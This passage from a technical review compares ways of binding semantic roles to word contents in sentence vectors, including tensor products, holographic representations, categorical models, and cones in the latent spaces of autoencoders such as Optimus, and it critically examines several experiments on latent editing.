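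The construction also gives a sensible measure of similarity. The inner product of two pairs is the product of two inner products, one for the fillers and one for the roles:

$$(f\otimes r)\cdot(f'\otimes r')=(f\cdot f')(r\cdot r')$$

If the roles are at right angles, the similarity of two sentences is the sum, over roles, of the similarity between their fillers. "Birds require oxygen" is close to "animals require oxygen" because they differ in only one filler, and the two fillers are similar words. In the example above, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have similarity zero, although they contain the same words.

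The algebra does not determine what the roles should be. If roles are grammatical positions, "the dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" get different matrices, but if they are semantic roles, the two sentences get the same matrix. Roles can also be contexts. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) describes a scheme for strings in which a symbol's role is "preceded by x and followed by y". A claim that a network uses tensor products is therefore incomplete without a list of roles.

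A matrix whose columns are fillers looks nothing like the latent vector of a trained network, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems. McCoy and colleagues allow a further linear step, so that the final encoding is

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

with $W$ and $b$ the same for every sentence. For a fixed role, $W(f\otimes r)$ is a linear function of the filler, so each role in effect has its own matrix, and $E = M_{\text{subj}}\,\text{dog} + M_{\text{obj}}\,\text{man} + b$. This covers the changes of basis that prediction leaves open. Whatever the basis, the encodings of sentences must satisfy equations such as

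$$E(\text{dogs eat plants})-E(\text{dogs eat meat})+E(\text{cats eat meat})=E(\text{cats eat plants})$$

Sentences built from unrelated pair vectors also satisfy this equation, since it only requires that the parts be added together. The two proposals differ on pairs that have never occurred. With tensor products, the vector for a hedgehog as object follows from the vectors for "hedgehog" and "object". McCoy and colleagues use this difference to tell the proposals apart in trained networks.

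### The price in dimensions

Fillers of 300 numbers and ten independent roles give a representation of 3,000 numbers, which is a manageable size. Nesting makes representations much larger. In "the fox that chased the dog ate the hen", the subject of "ate" has a subject and an object inside it. The standard solution, described in *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), is to use one tensor product representation as the filler in another, but each level multiplies the size again. With fillers of 100 numbers and role vectors of ten numbers, five levels require $100\times10^5=10^7$ numbers. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), which presents a rival scheme of fixed size, cites an estimate of the same order of magnitude by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for a five-level embedding.

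Optimus is at the other extreme, with 32 latent dimensions. If it had to keep six independent roles and allow exact recovery of any filler vector, each filler could have only five dimensions. A vector that small can't hold an uncompressed tensor product for a realistic vocabulary, so if Optimus binds fillers to roles at all, it must compress the result.

Tony Plate developed one such form in the early 1990s, under the name of holographic reduced representations. Here roles, fillers and bound pairs all have the same number of dimensions, $N$. The binding operation is circular convolution,

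$$(b\circledast v)_\ell=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}b_k\,v_{\ell-k}$$

where positions wrap around, so that the one before position 0 is position $N-1$. As *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) explains, this projects the tensor product back onto $N$ dimensions. It takes the $N\times N$ table and sums it along wrapped diagonals.

Three dimensions are enough to see what is lost. Let subject = (1, 0, 0) and object = (0, 1, 0). Convolving a filler with the subject vector leaves it alone, and convolving it with the object vector moves each number one place to the right. With dog = (1, 0, 0), man = (0, 1, 0) and cat = (0, 0, 1),

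$$\text{dog bites man}=(1,0,0)+(0,0,1)=(1,0,1)$$

$$\text{man bites dog}=(0,1,0)+(0,1,0)=(0,2,0)$$

The sentences have different vectors, and each vector uses three numbers where the tensor product would use nine. But "cat bites cat" is (0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0), which is (1, 0, 1) again. Unbinding the subject of this vector gives dog and cat in equal parts, so a reader can't tell which sentence was stored.

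Plate's method avoids most such collisions by using random vectors with many dimensions. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the entries are independent draws with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. Unbinding uses circular correlation, which undoes the convolution on average. It returns the right filler plus noise at least as large as the signal. For a sentence with two pairs, the cosine similarity between the retrieved vector and the correct filler is roughly 0.58 ($1/\sqrt3$, since the filler and two noise terms have about equal length). With $N=1{,}000$, an unrelated word would usually score within a few hundredths of zero. A "clean-up" step compares the result with every known filler and keeps the closest, which is usually the dog. Plate showed that the number of pairs one vector can hold grows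 in proportion to $N$.

Convolution also loses the order of nested roles because it is commutative and associative, as *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) notes. Binding a word to "owner" and then to "friend" gives the same vector as binding it to "friend" and then to "owner", so a sentence about the dog's owner's friend is hard to tell from one about the dog's friend's owner. Some variants of the method replace convolution with matrix multiplication, which is not commutative.

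McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes in this family, including Plate's, are special cases of their linearly transformed tensor products, since summing along diagonals is a linear map. A successful fit to a trained network therefore shows that the network's representation is a sum of filler-role products, but not which compression the network uses.

### Verbs as functions

In all these schemes the verb is one more filler. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, give it a different job. Clark had earlier proposed, with Stephen Pulman, multiplying everything in a sentence together:

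$$(\text{John}\otimes\text{subj})\otimes\text{likes}\otimes(\text{Mary}\otimes\text{obj})$$

Every extra word enlarges the space that contains such a product. Inner products exist only between vectors in the same space, so we can compare only sentences with the same grammatical structure. Coecke and colleagues also object that nobody has a method for finding the role vectors. Their objection about comparison applies fully to products like this one and to nested structures, but hardly to Smolensky's sum for simple clauses, where a missing role contributes zero.

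Their own model starts from grammar. A noun has type $n$ and a statement type $s$. A transitive verb has type $n^r s\,n^l$, which means that it needs a noun on its left and a noun on its right to make a statement. In "John likes Mary" the types are

$$n\,(n^r s\,n^l)\,n\;\to\; s$$

because $n\,n^r$ cancels and so does $n^l n$. The mathematics of these types has the same structure as that of vector spaces with tensor products (both are compact closed categories, hence the name "categorical model"), which lets Coecke and colleagues turn each cancellation into an inner product. The verb becomes a three-way array of numbers $c_{ijk}$, with one index for the subject, one for the sentence and one for the object. If the subject has coordinates $v_i$ and the object $w_k$, the sentence is the vector

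$$s_j=\sum_{i,k}c_{ijk}\,v_i\,w_k$$

Suppose that a sentence's meaning is a single number, 1 for true and 0 for false. The array for "bites" then reduces to a matrix with a row for each possible subject and a column for each possible object. If the dog bit the man and nobody else bit anyone, then with dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1),

$$\text{bites}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{dog}^{T}\,\text{bites}\;\text{man}=1,\qquad \text{man}^{T}\,\text{bites}\;\text{dog}=0$$

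No vector stands for "subject". Being the subject consists in filling the verb's first slot.

Grammatical words such as "not" can also act on meanings. Coecke and colleagues use two sentence dimensions, for true and false, and represent "not" as a matrix that swaps them. They define "likes" as three quarters "loves" and one quarter "hates". If John loves Mary, the sentence "John likes Mary" has an inner product of 3/4 with "John loves Mary" and 1/4 with "John hates Mary", and changing "likes" to "does not like" swaps the two values. The inner product of "John likes Mary" with its own negation is 3/8, which they admit may seem odd. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, as their definition of similarity requires, raises the value to 0.6, which seems odder. This treatment of negation still improves on role labels, where "not" only fills a slot called ARGM-NEG and does not change the rest of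 the sentence.

Every complete sentence ends up in the same space, so one can compare a positive sentence with a negative one, or a short one with a long one. But verbs need large arrays. If nouns have 300 dimensions and sentences 100, each transitive verb needs $300\times100\times300$, or nine million, numbers. Coecke and colleagues left practical questions, including how to learn such arrays, for later. Their model also gives no general way to recover the participants from a sentence's vector. In the truth-value version, for example, every true sentence becomes the number 1. A larger sentence space might preserve who bit whom, but only if somebody designs or trains it to.

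### Words as tests of things

A vector for "dog" doesn't distinguish the word from the animal it refers to. *Autoencoding Pixies* (Emerson, 2020) builds on functional distributional semantics, a framework that represents the two separately, which Emerson and Ann Copestake introduced in 2016. A vector of features, called a pixie, represents each entity in the situation a sentence describes. A word is a function that takes a pixie and returns the probability that the word is true of it. In machine learning terms, the word is a binary classifier, so "pepper" should give a value close to 1 for a red pepper and close to 0 for a dog.

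Events count as entities here. Fabiani (2022), in *Gaussian Pixie Autoencoder*, breaks "John butters toast" into five statements:

$$\text{John}(x),\quad \text{butters}(z),\quad \text{toast}(y),\quad \text{ARG1}(z,x),\quad \text{ARG2}(z,y)$$

Entity $x$ is John, event $z$ is buttering and entity $y$ is toast. Two labelled links show how $x$ and $y$ take part in $z$. (The links are numbered differently from PropBank's roles, where John would be ARG0.) Binding a word to its role doesn't require multiplying their vectors, because each participant keeps its own vector and the links mark its role. The same two links can join any event to its participants.

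Pixies in Emerson's model consist of zeros and ones, and training fits two sets of parameters. The "world model" says which situations are likely:

$$P(\text{situation})\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{x\to y}\sum_{i,j}w^{(l)}_{ij}\,x_i\,y_j\Big)$$

The outer sum goes over the links, and each link label $l$ has its own weight matrix. A high weight means that feature $i$ at one end of such a link is likely to occur with feature $j$ at the other. The "lexical model" gives each word $r$ a weight vector $v^{(r)}$ and sets the probability that the word is true of $x$ to $\sigma(v^{(r)}\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The observed words are then selected from the words that are true of each entity, and words with a higher probability of being true are more likely to appear.

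Context can then change the pixie while the word's function stays the same. "The child cut the cake" and "the gardener cut the grass" use the same function for "cut" but need different pixies for the event, since one involves a knife and the other a lawnmower. Functions can also represent how categories are related. "A bird is a kind of animal" means that the function for "animal" is at least as high as the function for "bird" on every pixie, and this relation justifies replacing one term with the other. If each word were a single point, "bird" and "animal" could be near each other, but their closeness would not show which category includes the other.

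Emerson stresses the connection to logic, and cites a proof by Edward Grefenstette that the tensor model of Coecke and colleagues can't handle quantifiers such as "every". In functional distributional semantics, quantifying over entities means calculating with probabilities of truth. But quantification is added on top of the role structure. Emerson trains on graphs with nodes only for content words, so "every picture tells a story" and "the story was told by a picture" come from the same graph.

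All this makes training computationally intensive. The pixies are unobserved, and finding their exact probabilities means summing over every possible situation. Emerson trains a neural network to approximate these probabilities, and the resulting model beat BERT on tests of similarity in context and of composition. Fabiani later made pixies continuous and beat both Emerson's model and BERT on one task, with satisfactory results on the other. The framework still has no single vector for the sentence, so it would need further work before it could be used with a bottleneck like that of Optimus.

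### Role-content pairs as cones

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2022), in *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder*, wanted a description of roles that would fit exactly such a bottleneck. (They revised the paper in 2025, and it forms the basis of a chapter in Zhang's thesis.) They begin in Smolensky's notation, with a sentence as a combination of terms $c_i\otimes r_i$, where $c_i$ is a content such as "animals" and $r_i$ a role such as ARG0. They then associate each role-content pair with a region of the latent space, and the region is a convex cone:

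$$C=\Big\{\sum_i\alpha_i v_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

The cone contains every vector you can make by stretching, shrinking and adding the generating vectors $v_i$, without subtracting. In two dimensions, a typical cone is a wedge with its tip at the origin. Cones fit the idea that features correspond to directions, because stretching a vector keeps it in the cone. They also allow the same pair to have somewhat different vectors in different sentences.

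The vector for ARG0-animals must be able to vary, because if it were always the same product $c\otimes r$, its cone would be a single ray. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this cone with whole sentences as generators: "animals require something", "animals eat food" and "animals use soil". On this reading, the cone of a pair consists of all nonnegative combinations of the vectors of sentences that contain the pair.

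Zhang and colleagues assume that the space of sentence meanings is the union of all the cones. From this they draw the proposition that the intersection of a sentence's cones determines where it lies, so "animals require oxygen" lies where the cones for ARG0-animals, the predicate "require" and ARG1-oxygen overlap. They write the sentence as equal to this intersection, but the definition implies only that the sentence's vector belongs to it, because the vector is one of the generators of each cone. Other sentences may belong there as well.

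In Smolensky's scheme the intersection does pin the sentence down. Return to the 2 × 2 matrices and build the cone for "dog as subject" from "dog bites dog" and "dog bites man", and the cone for "man as object" from "dog bites man" and "man bites man". Their members have the forms

$$\begin{pmatrix}a+b&a\\0&b\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}c&0\\d&c+d\end{pmatrix}$$

with no letter negative. A matrix of both forms must have $a=d=0$ and $b=c$. Only "dog bites man" and its rescaled copies remain. So the proposal is coherent, and there is at least one way of writing sentences as vectors for which it is true.

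### What survives arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues use the cones to explain why adding or blending latent vectors often keeps what two sentences have in common. The argument is short. Let $z_1=\sum\alpha_i v_i$ and $z_2=\sum\beta_i v_i$ lie in the same cone, with all the $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ nonnegative. Then

$$z_1+z_2=\sum_i(\alpha_i+\beta_i)\,v_i$$

$$(1-k)z_1+kz_2=\sum_i\big((1-k)\alpha_i+k\beta_i\big)v_i\qquad(0\le k\le1)$$

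The coefficients stay nonnegative when we add two vectors in the cone or interpolate between them, so the result is also in the cone. The difference has coefficients $\alpha_i-\beta_i$, which may be negative. For example, in the cone generated by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum of (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (3, 3), which is inside the cone, but their difference is (−1, 1), which is outside. Blending two sentences about animals should therefore give another sentence about animals, but subtracting one from the other may not.

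Tensor products make a sharper prediction about subtraction. "Dog bites man" minus "dog bites dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and unbinding the subject gives (0, 0). The shared dog has cancelled completely. Subtraction is therefore a more informative experiment than interpolation, which preserves a feature in any convex region, including a ball far from the origin that is no cone at all. Addition also tests more than interpolation does, since adding two vectors from such a ball usually lands outside it.

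The proof is about regions, but an experimenter sees only the sentences that the decoder writes. For the result to apply to those sentences, every point in the ARG0-animals cone must decode to a sentence with animals as its agent. The definition gives only the converse, that every sentence with animals as its agent lies in the cone. The vector for "plants require oxygen" could lie between the vectors for two such sentences, and a path between them could then pass through it without leaving the cone.

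How serious this is depends on the width of the cones, and they can be very wide. The following example is the present author's own and does not come from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose that three sentences with animals as their agent have the latent vectors

$$(1,0),\qquad(-1,1),\qquad(-1,-1)$$

Nonnegative combinations of these three vectors cover the whole plane. Twice the first plus the other two is zero, so the opposite of each vector is a nonnegative combination of the others. Since the vectors span the plane, every point is then in their cone. The point (−3, 1), for instance, is $2(-1,1)+(-1,-1)$. The cone for ARG0-animals therefore contains every sentence about plants, and intersecting it with other cones removes nothing from them. Interpolation and subtraction both keep vectors inside the cone, but membership no longer provides any information about animals.

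In 32 dimensions, 33 vectors can be enough to generate a cone that fills the whole space. If the vectors point in random directions, a theorem that James Wendel published in 1962 implies that 64 of them do this with probability one half, and with many more it is almost certain. Real latent vectors are not random, and a feature that pushes its sentences to one side of the origin will have a cone smaller than the whole space. But training pulls the vectors of Optimus towards a standard Gaussian, which surrounds the origin, so a common feature could easily have sentences all around it. This is simple to check in principle, because a cone is smaller than the whole space exactly when some nonzero direction $h$ satisfies $h\cdot v_i\ge0$ for all its generators $v_i$. Zhang and colleagues propose classifier accuracy and recall as measures of how separate and how dense the regions are. Regions can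 score well on both without being cones, since a classifier may separate two clusters that each surround the origin.

### What each scheme makes explicit

| Scheme | Where the binding is | What the sentence's vector reveals | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | In the product of a filler and a role | Each filler, exactly if the roles are independent | Size multiplies with nesting |
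| Holographic representation | In a compressed product | Each filler plus noise | Needs a list of known fillers |
| Categorical model | In the slots of the verb | Truth or similarity, not necessarily the participants | A very large array for each verb |
| Functional distributional semantics | In labelled links between entities | No single vector; one for each entity | Inference is only approximate |
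| Role-content cones | In membership of regions | Role-content pairs, if the regions are narrow and exclude other sentences | No rule for computing the vector |

Tensor products are the most convenient for changing "animals require oxygen" to "birds require oxygen". One adds (birds − animals) ⊗ ARG0, and the same shift works in any sentence with animals as its agent. The holographic edit is just as simple, but the decoder has to handle noise. In the categorical model, one recomputes the sentence from its words, and in Emerson's framework, one changes a word and infers the entities again. The cones define where the new vector should be but not which direction to move, so editing a sentence with them also requires a search procedure.

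The order reverses for determining whether the edit is a valid inference. Emerson's functions can express that everything true of all animals is true of birds. Tensor products and cones, like the role labels they use, leave out "all" and "some". Adding a quantifier role to either would put the word "some" in the vector without giving any rule for what follows from it.

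## Training autoencoders to separate roles and word contents

To build models with this geometry, Zhang and several co-authors have trained a series of autoencoders on the science sentences, each using a method to give role-content pairs their own regions of the latent space. Most build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training objective already encourages some of this separation.

### The variational autoencoder's objective

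An ordinary autoencoder maps each sentence to a single point. Nothing in its training concerns the space between the points, so an edit that moves a vector into a gap can make the decoder write nonsense. The encoder of a VAE produces a small cloud instead, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent dimension. The decoder receives a random point from the cloud,

$$z_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

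where $\varepsilon_i$ is a draw from a standard bell curve. Any nearby point might have come up, so nearby points have to decode to much the same sentence.

The loss for a sentence $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss. It adds up the next-token losses over the sentence when the decoder has both $z$ and the preceding words. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the cloud $q(z|x)$ is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, each dimension contributes

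$$\tfrac12\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big)$$

The penalty is zero for a cloud with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 2.3 nats for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 (a nat is 1.44 bits).

The KL term keeps each sentence's distribution over $z$ near the origin and stops it from shrinking to a point, which leaves fewer gaps in the latent space. But it also penalizes information, because its average over all sentences is an upper limit on how much information about the sentence $z$ can carry to the decoder. If the KL term falls to zero, every sentence has the same distribution and $z$ carries no information about the sentence.

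Researchers call this failure posterior collapse, and it is a particular risk with text. During training the decoder receives the correct preceding words, so after "animals require oxygen for" it can predict "survival" without $z$. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) traces the problem to decoders strong enough to model language without a latent variable. Bowman and colleagues had already reported it in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), where their VAE encoded very little in $z$ unless they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder.

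Zhang and colleagues use two other remedies. They multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$ that rises from 0 to 1 in cycles, which periodically weakens the penalty on encoding information. They also replace each dimension's KL with $\max(\lambda,\mathrm{KL}_i)$. Once a dimension's KL is below $\lambda$, reducing it further doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the model to discard that information. *LlaMaVAE* (2023), which attaches a latent space to the language model LLaMA-7B, sets $\lambda=1$ both for its own model and for Optimus. With 32 dimensions, this setting would let the encoder use up to 32 nats, or 46 bits, before the KL penalty increases. That is enough to pick three or four words from a list of 10,000 equally likely ones.

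### How Optimus passes the vector to GPT-2

In *Optimus* (2020), Li and colleagues combined this objective with two pre-trained models. BERT reads the sentence and summarises it in a single vector, from which learned layers compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. GPT-2 then has to write the sentence from $z$. At each position, GPT-2 computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every position so far, and takes a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. This operation is called attention. Optimus projects $z$ to the right size and inserts it as one extra position:

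$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[z;K]^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)[z;V]$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. The notation $[z;K]$ means $z$ stacked on top of $K$, and $d$ is the size of a key, here 64. The softmax function turns scores into weights that sum to one.

The latent vector therefore shares the attention weight with the words. Suppose that eight earlier words all have a score of 0. If $z$ also has a score of 0, its weight is one ninth, or 11%. A score of 3 gives it 72%, and a score of −3 gives it only 0.6%, which makes the output almost what GPT-2 would have computed without $z$. Each layer of GPT-2 has many such attention operations, called heads, and training can reduce $z$'s weight to almost nothing in any of them by adjusting the queries. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Zhang,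 Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that most heads in Optimus are likely to ignore the vector, especially in the lower layers, which handle the meanings of individual words. Those are the layers one would most want $z$ to influence when changing "animals" to "birds".

Optimus also makes mistakes when nothing has been edited. Zhang and colleagues measured how well it reproduces science sentences using BLEU, which scores the overlap of word sequences with the original from 0 to 1. With pre-trained weights, Optimus scored 0.61 with 32 latent dimensions and 0.68 with 768. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the model was under-trained and could control only sentences of moderate length.

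### Measuring disentanglement

Many disentanglement metrics come from work on images and ask whether factors of variation line up with individual latent dimensions. The mutual information gap is a good example. For a factor $v$, one finds the dimension $z_a$ that gives the most information about $v$ and the runner-up $z_b$, and computes

$$\frac{I(z_a;v)-I(z_b;v)}{H(v)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(v)$ is the entropy of the factor, the amount of information it takes to specify it.

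In the earlier code, one number records the agent (animal or plant) and the other records the tense. If all four combinations are equally common, the first number gives one bit about the agent and the second gives none, so the gap is 1. The mixed code stores the sum and the difference of these two numbers. Each gives half a bit about the agent, because it identifies the agent when it is 2 or −2 and gives no information when it is 0. The gap is therefore 0, although a linear classifier can still identify the agent every time.

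Zhang and colleagues list several alternatives in their survey:

| Metric | What it checks |
|---|---|
| $z_{\text{min\_var}}$ error | Whether one dimension varies much less than the others across sentences that share a factor's value |
| Modularity | Whether each dimension has information about only one factor |
| Disentanglement score | The same, using the importance a classifier gives to each dimension |
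| Completeness | Whether each factor depends on only one dimension |
| Informativeness | How accurately a classifier predicts the factor from the whole vector |
| Explicitness | How well a linear boundary separates the values of the factor |

The mixed code would score perfectly on informativeness and explicitness and badly on all the other metrics. The appropriate kind of metric depends on whether the intended edit changes a single dimension or moves along a learned direction.

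For the role experiments, Zhang and colleagues mainly use classifier accuracy and recall. Recall is the share of a class that the classifier finds, so calling it density is misleading. A sparse cluster can have perfect recall if it lies far from all the others.

### Conditioning the latent space on roles

One way to bring roles into Optimus is to train it with the sequence of role labels, $r$, as a second input. For "animals require oxygen for survival", $r$ is ARG0, verb, ARG1, ARGM-PRP. Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed prior with one that the model computes from $r$, and the loss becomes

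$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,r)}\big[\log p(x|z,r)\big]+\beta\sum_i\max\big[\lambda,\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_i|x,r)\,\|\,p(z_i|r)\big)\big]$$

Sentences with the same role sequence now have the same prior, which draws them towards the same part of the latent space. The labels contain no words, so the prior does not separate "animals require oxygen for survival" from "plants require sunlight for growth". Any separation between ARG0-animals and ARG0-plants has to come from training the model to reconstruct the words.

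The formula doesn't even guarantee that different role sequences occupy different regions, because both the prior and the decoder receive $r$. If all the vectors for one role sequence and their prior were shifted by the same fixed amount, the decoder could undo the shift and the loss would not change. The decoder could not do this if it received only $z$, as in the original Optimus, because $z$ would then be its only source of information about the roles.

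One way Zhang and colleagues examined the trained space was traversal, in which they resampled one dimension of a sentence's vector, kept the rest and decoded the result. From "an automobile is a kind of vehicle" they obtained "an automobile is a kind of moving object" and "an airplane is a kind of vehicle". Either the category or the subject can change, so the examples show that similar sentences lie close together in the space, but not that any dimension controls a role.

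Zhang and colleagues first plotted the latent vectors and found no clear separation of role-content pairs, which they attribute to the small number of sentences per pair. They generated more sentences by traversal, kept those with the right role and content, and plotted again, and this time the clusters separated. They argue that an entangled space would have stayed just as mixed with the extra points. The plotting method, t-SNE, weakens this argument because it places near neighbours together. Traversal gives each original sentence close neighbours with the same label, and these can form a separate cluster in the plot even if the original points are intermingled.

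Interpolation worked well between similar sentences. A path from a sentence about a beach ball to one about an atom passed through sentences about a balloon, a magnet, a neutron and a proton, all with the verb "is". Interpolation worked less well between a plain statement about protons and a conditional sentence about atoms. That path went through "1 in 6000 is equal to 27 in 10 years", so the KL term had evidently left some gaps in the latent space.

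In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues added or subtracted the vectors of two sentences that share a role-content pair, then examined sentences near the result. Adding two sentences about what animals require gave sentences such as "animals eat plants" and "animals produce milk". Subtracting "the water is warm" from "water vapor is invisible" gave sentences about quartz and igneous rocks. Across all pairs with a matching role, addition preserved the shared pair more often than subtraction, as the cone account predicts. The verb "is" often survived subtraction too, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its wide spread across the space. A verb found almost everywhere will survive many operations whether or not it has a cone, so its survival under addition is weak evidence for the cone account.

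The most direct attempt at control uses a decision tree, a classifier that asks yes-or-no questions about single dimensions, such as whether dimension 21 is at most −0.035. To change "causes" to "means", Zhang and colleagues encode sentences containing each verb and train a tree to tell them apart. They then find the shortest route in the tree from a "causes" region to a "means" region and change the sentence's coordinates one at a time to meet the conditions on that route. Of 100 sentences with "cause", 71 ended up with "mean". With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 80%.

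This count covers only the verb. One edit began with "fire causes chemical change" and passed through "smoke can cause harm to organisms" and "fire destroys material" before reaching "fire means chemical change", which is exactly the intended edit. Later steps then produced "waste means igneous metal" and finally "fire is corrosive". Another edit, meant to replace "water" with "something" in "water is a kind of substance", ended at "absorbing something is a kind of process". The result contains "something", but the subject is now an activity and the category has changed from substance to process.

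The classifier scores for the same three distinctions are uneven:

| Distinction | Accuracy ("separation") | Recall ("density") |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate: causes or means | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| ARG1: water or something | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Structure: conditional or simple sentence | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ARG1 is the best separated role, but its accuracy and recall can't both come from a balanced test. If both words were equally common, a classifier that found only 48% of the cases of one word couldn't have an accuracy above 0.74. If the recall is for one word, that word can make up at most about a tenth of the sentences, and always guessing the other word would have an accuracy of at least 0.9. The predicate result is better evidence because its accuracy and recall are both high.

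The score for structure is barely above chance if the two classes are equally common. This is surprising because conditional and simple sentences usually have different role sequences, which are what this design adds. The choice of classifier may partly explain the low score. A decision tree splits on one dimension at a time, so it can miss a distinction that a linear classifier would detect by combining dimensions. The experiments also lack scores for an Optimus trained without role labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the geometry comes from the labels.

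### Pulling sentences towards cluster centres

The role-conditioned model left considerable overlap between role-content regions. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*, address this by training an autoencoder built from BERT and GPT-2, freezing it, and adding a second network $T$ that rearranges its latent space. $T$ is invertible, so one can edit a vector in the new space, map it back and decode it with the original decoder.

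A typical invertible layer splits the vector into two halves, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone and stretches and shifts $b$ by amounts that depend on $a$:

$$b'=b\,e^{s(a)}+t(a)$$

Since $a$ is still available afterwards, one can recompute $s(a)$ and $t(a)$ and recover $b=(b'-t(a))\,e^{-s(a)}$. The functions $s$ and $t$ can be arbitrarily complicated. Later layers swap the halves so that every number can change.

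Let $E(x)$ be the autoencoder's vector for sentence $x$. With the signs arranged so that training minimises it, the supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert T(E(x))-\mu_{\text{cluster}}\rVert^2}{1-\sigma^2}-\log\big|\det T'(E(x))\big|\right]$$

where $\mu_{\text{cluster}}$ is the centre of the sentence's role-content cluster, such as ARG0-animals. The fraction pulls each sentence towards its centre. The logarithm measures how much $T$ expands or compresses the space nearby, and without it the network could reduce the loss by squeezing everything into a few points. Zhang and colleagues found $\sigma^2=0.6$ to work best, which gives each cluster a variance of 0.4 instead of 1. They also trained a version without labels, which has a standard Gaussian in place of the clusters.

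A sentence belongs to several clusters, one for each of its role-content pairs, but this loss uses only one centre per sentence. Training on ARG0 groups sentences about animals together whatever their verbs are, and does not train the model to separate different verbs.

To obtain enough sentences, Zhang and colleagues averaged the Optimus vectors of two sentences with a shared pair, resampled one dimension at a time, and decoded the results. They kept the sentences in which an automatic labeller found the target pair, until each cluster had 3,000. Classifiers then had to identify which of four words filled ARG0 (human, animal, plant or something), which of four verbs was the predicate (are, cause, is or require), or whether "animal" was ARG0, ARG1 or ARG2. The first two tasks in the table have accuracy scores, and the last has F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

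| Task | Classifier | Optimus | Invertible, no labels | Invertible, cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in ARG0 | Nearest neighbours | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
| Word in ARG0 | Naive Bayes | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| Predicate | Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.922 |
| Predicate | Naive Bayes | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Role of "animal" | Nearest neighbours | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.967 |
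| Role of "animal" | Naive Bayes | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.937 |

Cluster supervision gives the best score in every row, but with nearest neighbours the gains over Optimus are at most about one percentage point. Optimus's error rate on ARG0 was already only 2.8%, which left little to improve. Guessing at random among four equal classes would score 0.25, so all three models do represent the words. The enlarged clusters may have made the task easier, because many of their sentences come from blends of vectors in Optimus's space.

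The effect of the labels is clearer when comparing the two invertible networks, where supervision reduces nearest-neighbour errors on ARG0 from 6.2% to 2.1%. An invertible map neither adds nor removes information, so this change comes entirely from the geometry of the latent space. Compared with Optimus, the supervised network improves the Naive Bayes scores more than the nearest-neighbour scores in all three tasks. This may be partly because Naive Bayes assumes that coordinates vary independently within a class, and the supervised loss encourages round clusters that fit this assumption.

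Interpolation tests whether the reshaped latent space helps with generation. Optimus dropped the verb "require" when interpolating between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", producing intermediate sentences such as "humans convert food into animal prey" and "humans eat plants for food". The supervised network kept "require" in every sentence. Zhang and colleagues also interpolated between 200 sentence pairs that shared a role-content pair and found that the supervised network preserved the shared role-content pair best, with its clearest advantage on predicates.

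They measured the directness of the paths with a score called interpolation smoothness,

$$\mathrm{IS}=\frac{\delta(s_0,s_T)}{\sum_t\delta(s_t,s_{t+0.1})}$$

where $\delta$ is a distance in meaning between two sentences. The score is the distance from the first sentence to the last divided by the length of the path through all the sentences in between. Optimus averaged 0.220, which corresponds to a path about four and a half times as long as necessary. The supervised network averaged 0.282. However, the plain autoencoder scored 0.259 without any invertible network, so more than half of the improvement over Optimus came from removing the VAE's constraints. The score also has a blind spot. A path that repeats the first sentence nine times and then jumps to the last gets a perfect 1.

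Mapping vectors back and decoding them did not always return the original content. In a test on 100 vectors per word, "animal" was still in ARG0 in 86% of the decoded sentences from the supervised network and 89% from the unsupervised one. Since $T$ is invertible, it cannot cause these losses, which most likely come from the decoder or the automatic labeller. The losses limit the precision of any edit, even when the clusters separate well.

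### Separate vectors for syntax and meaning

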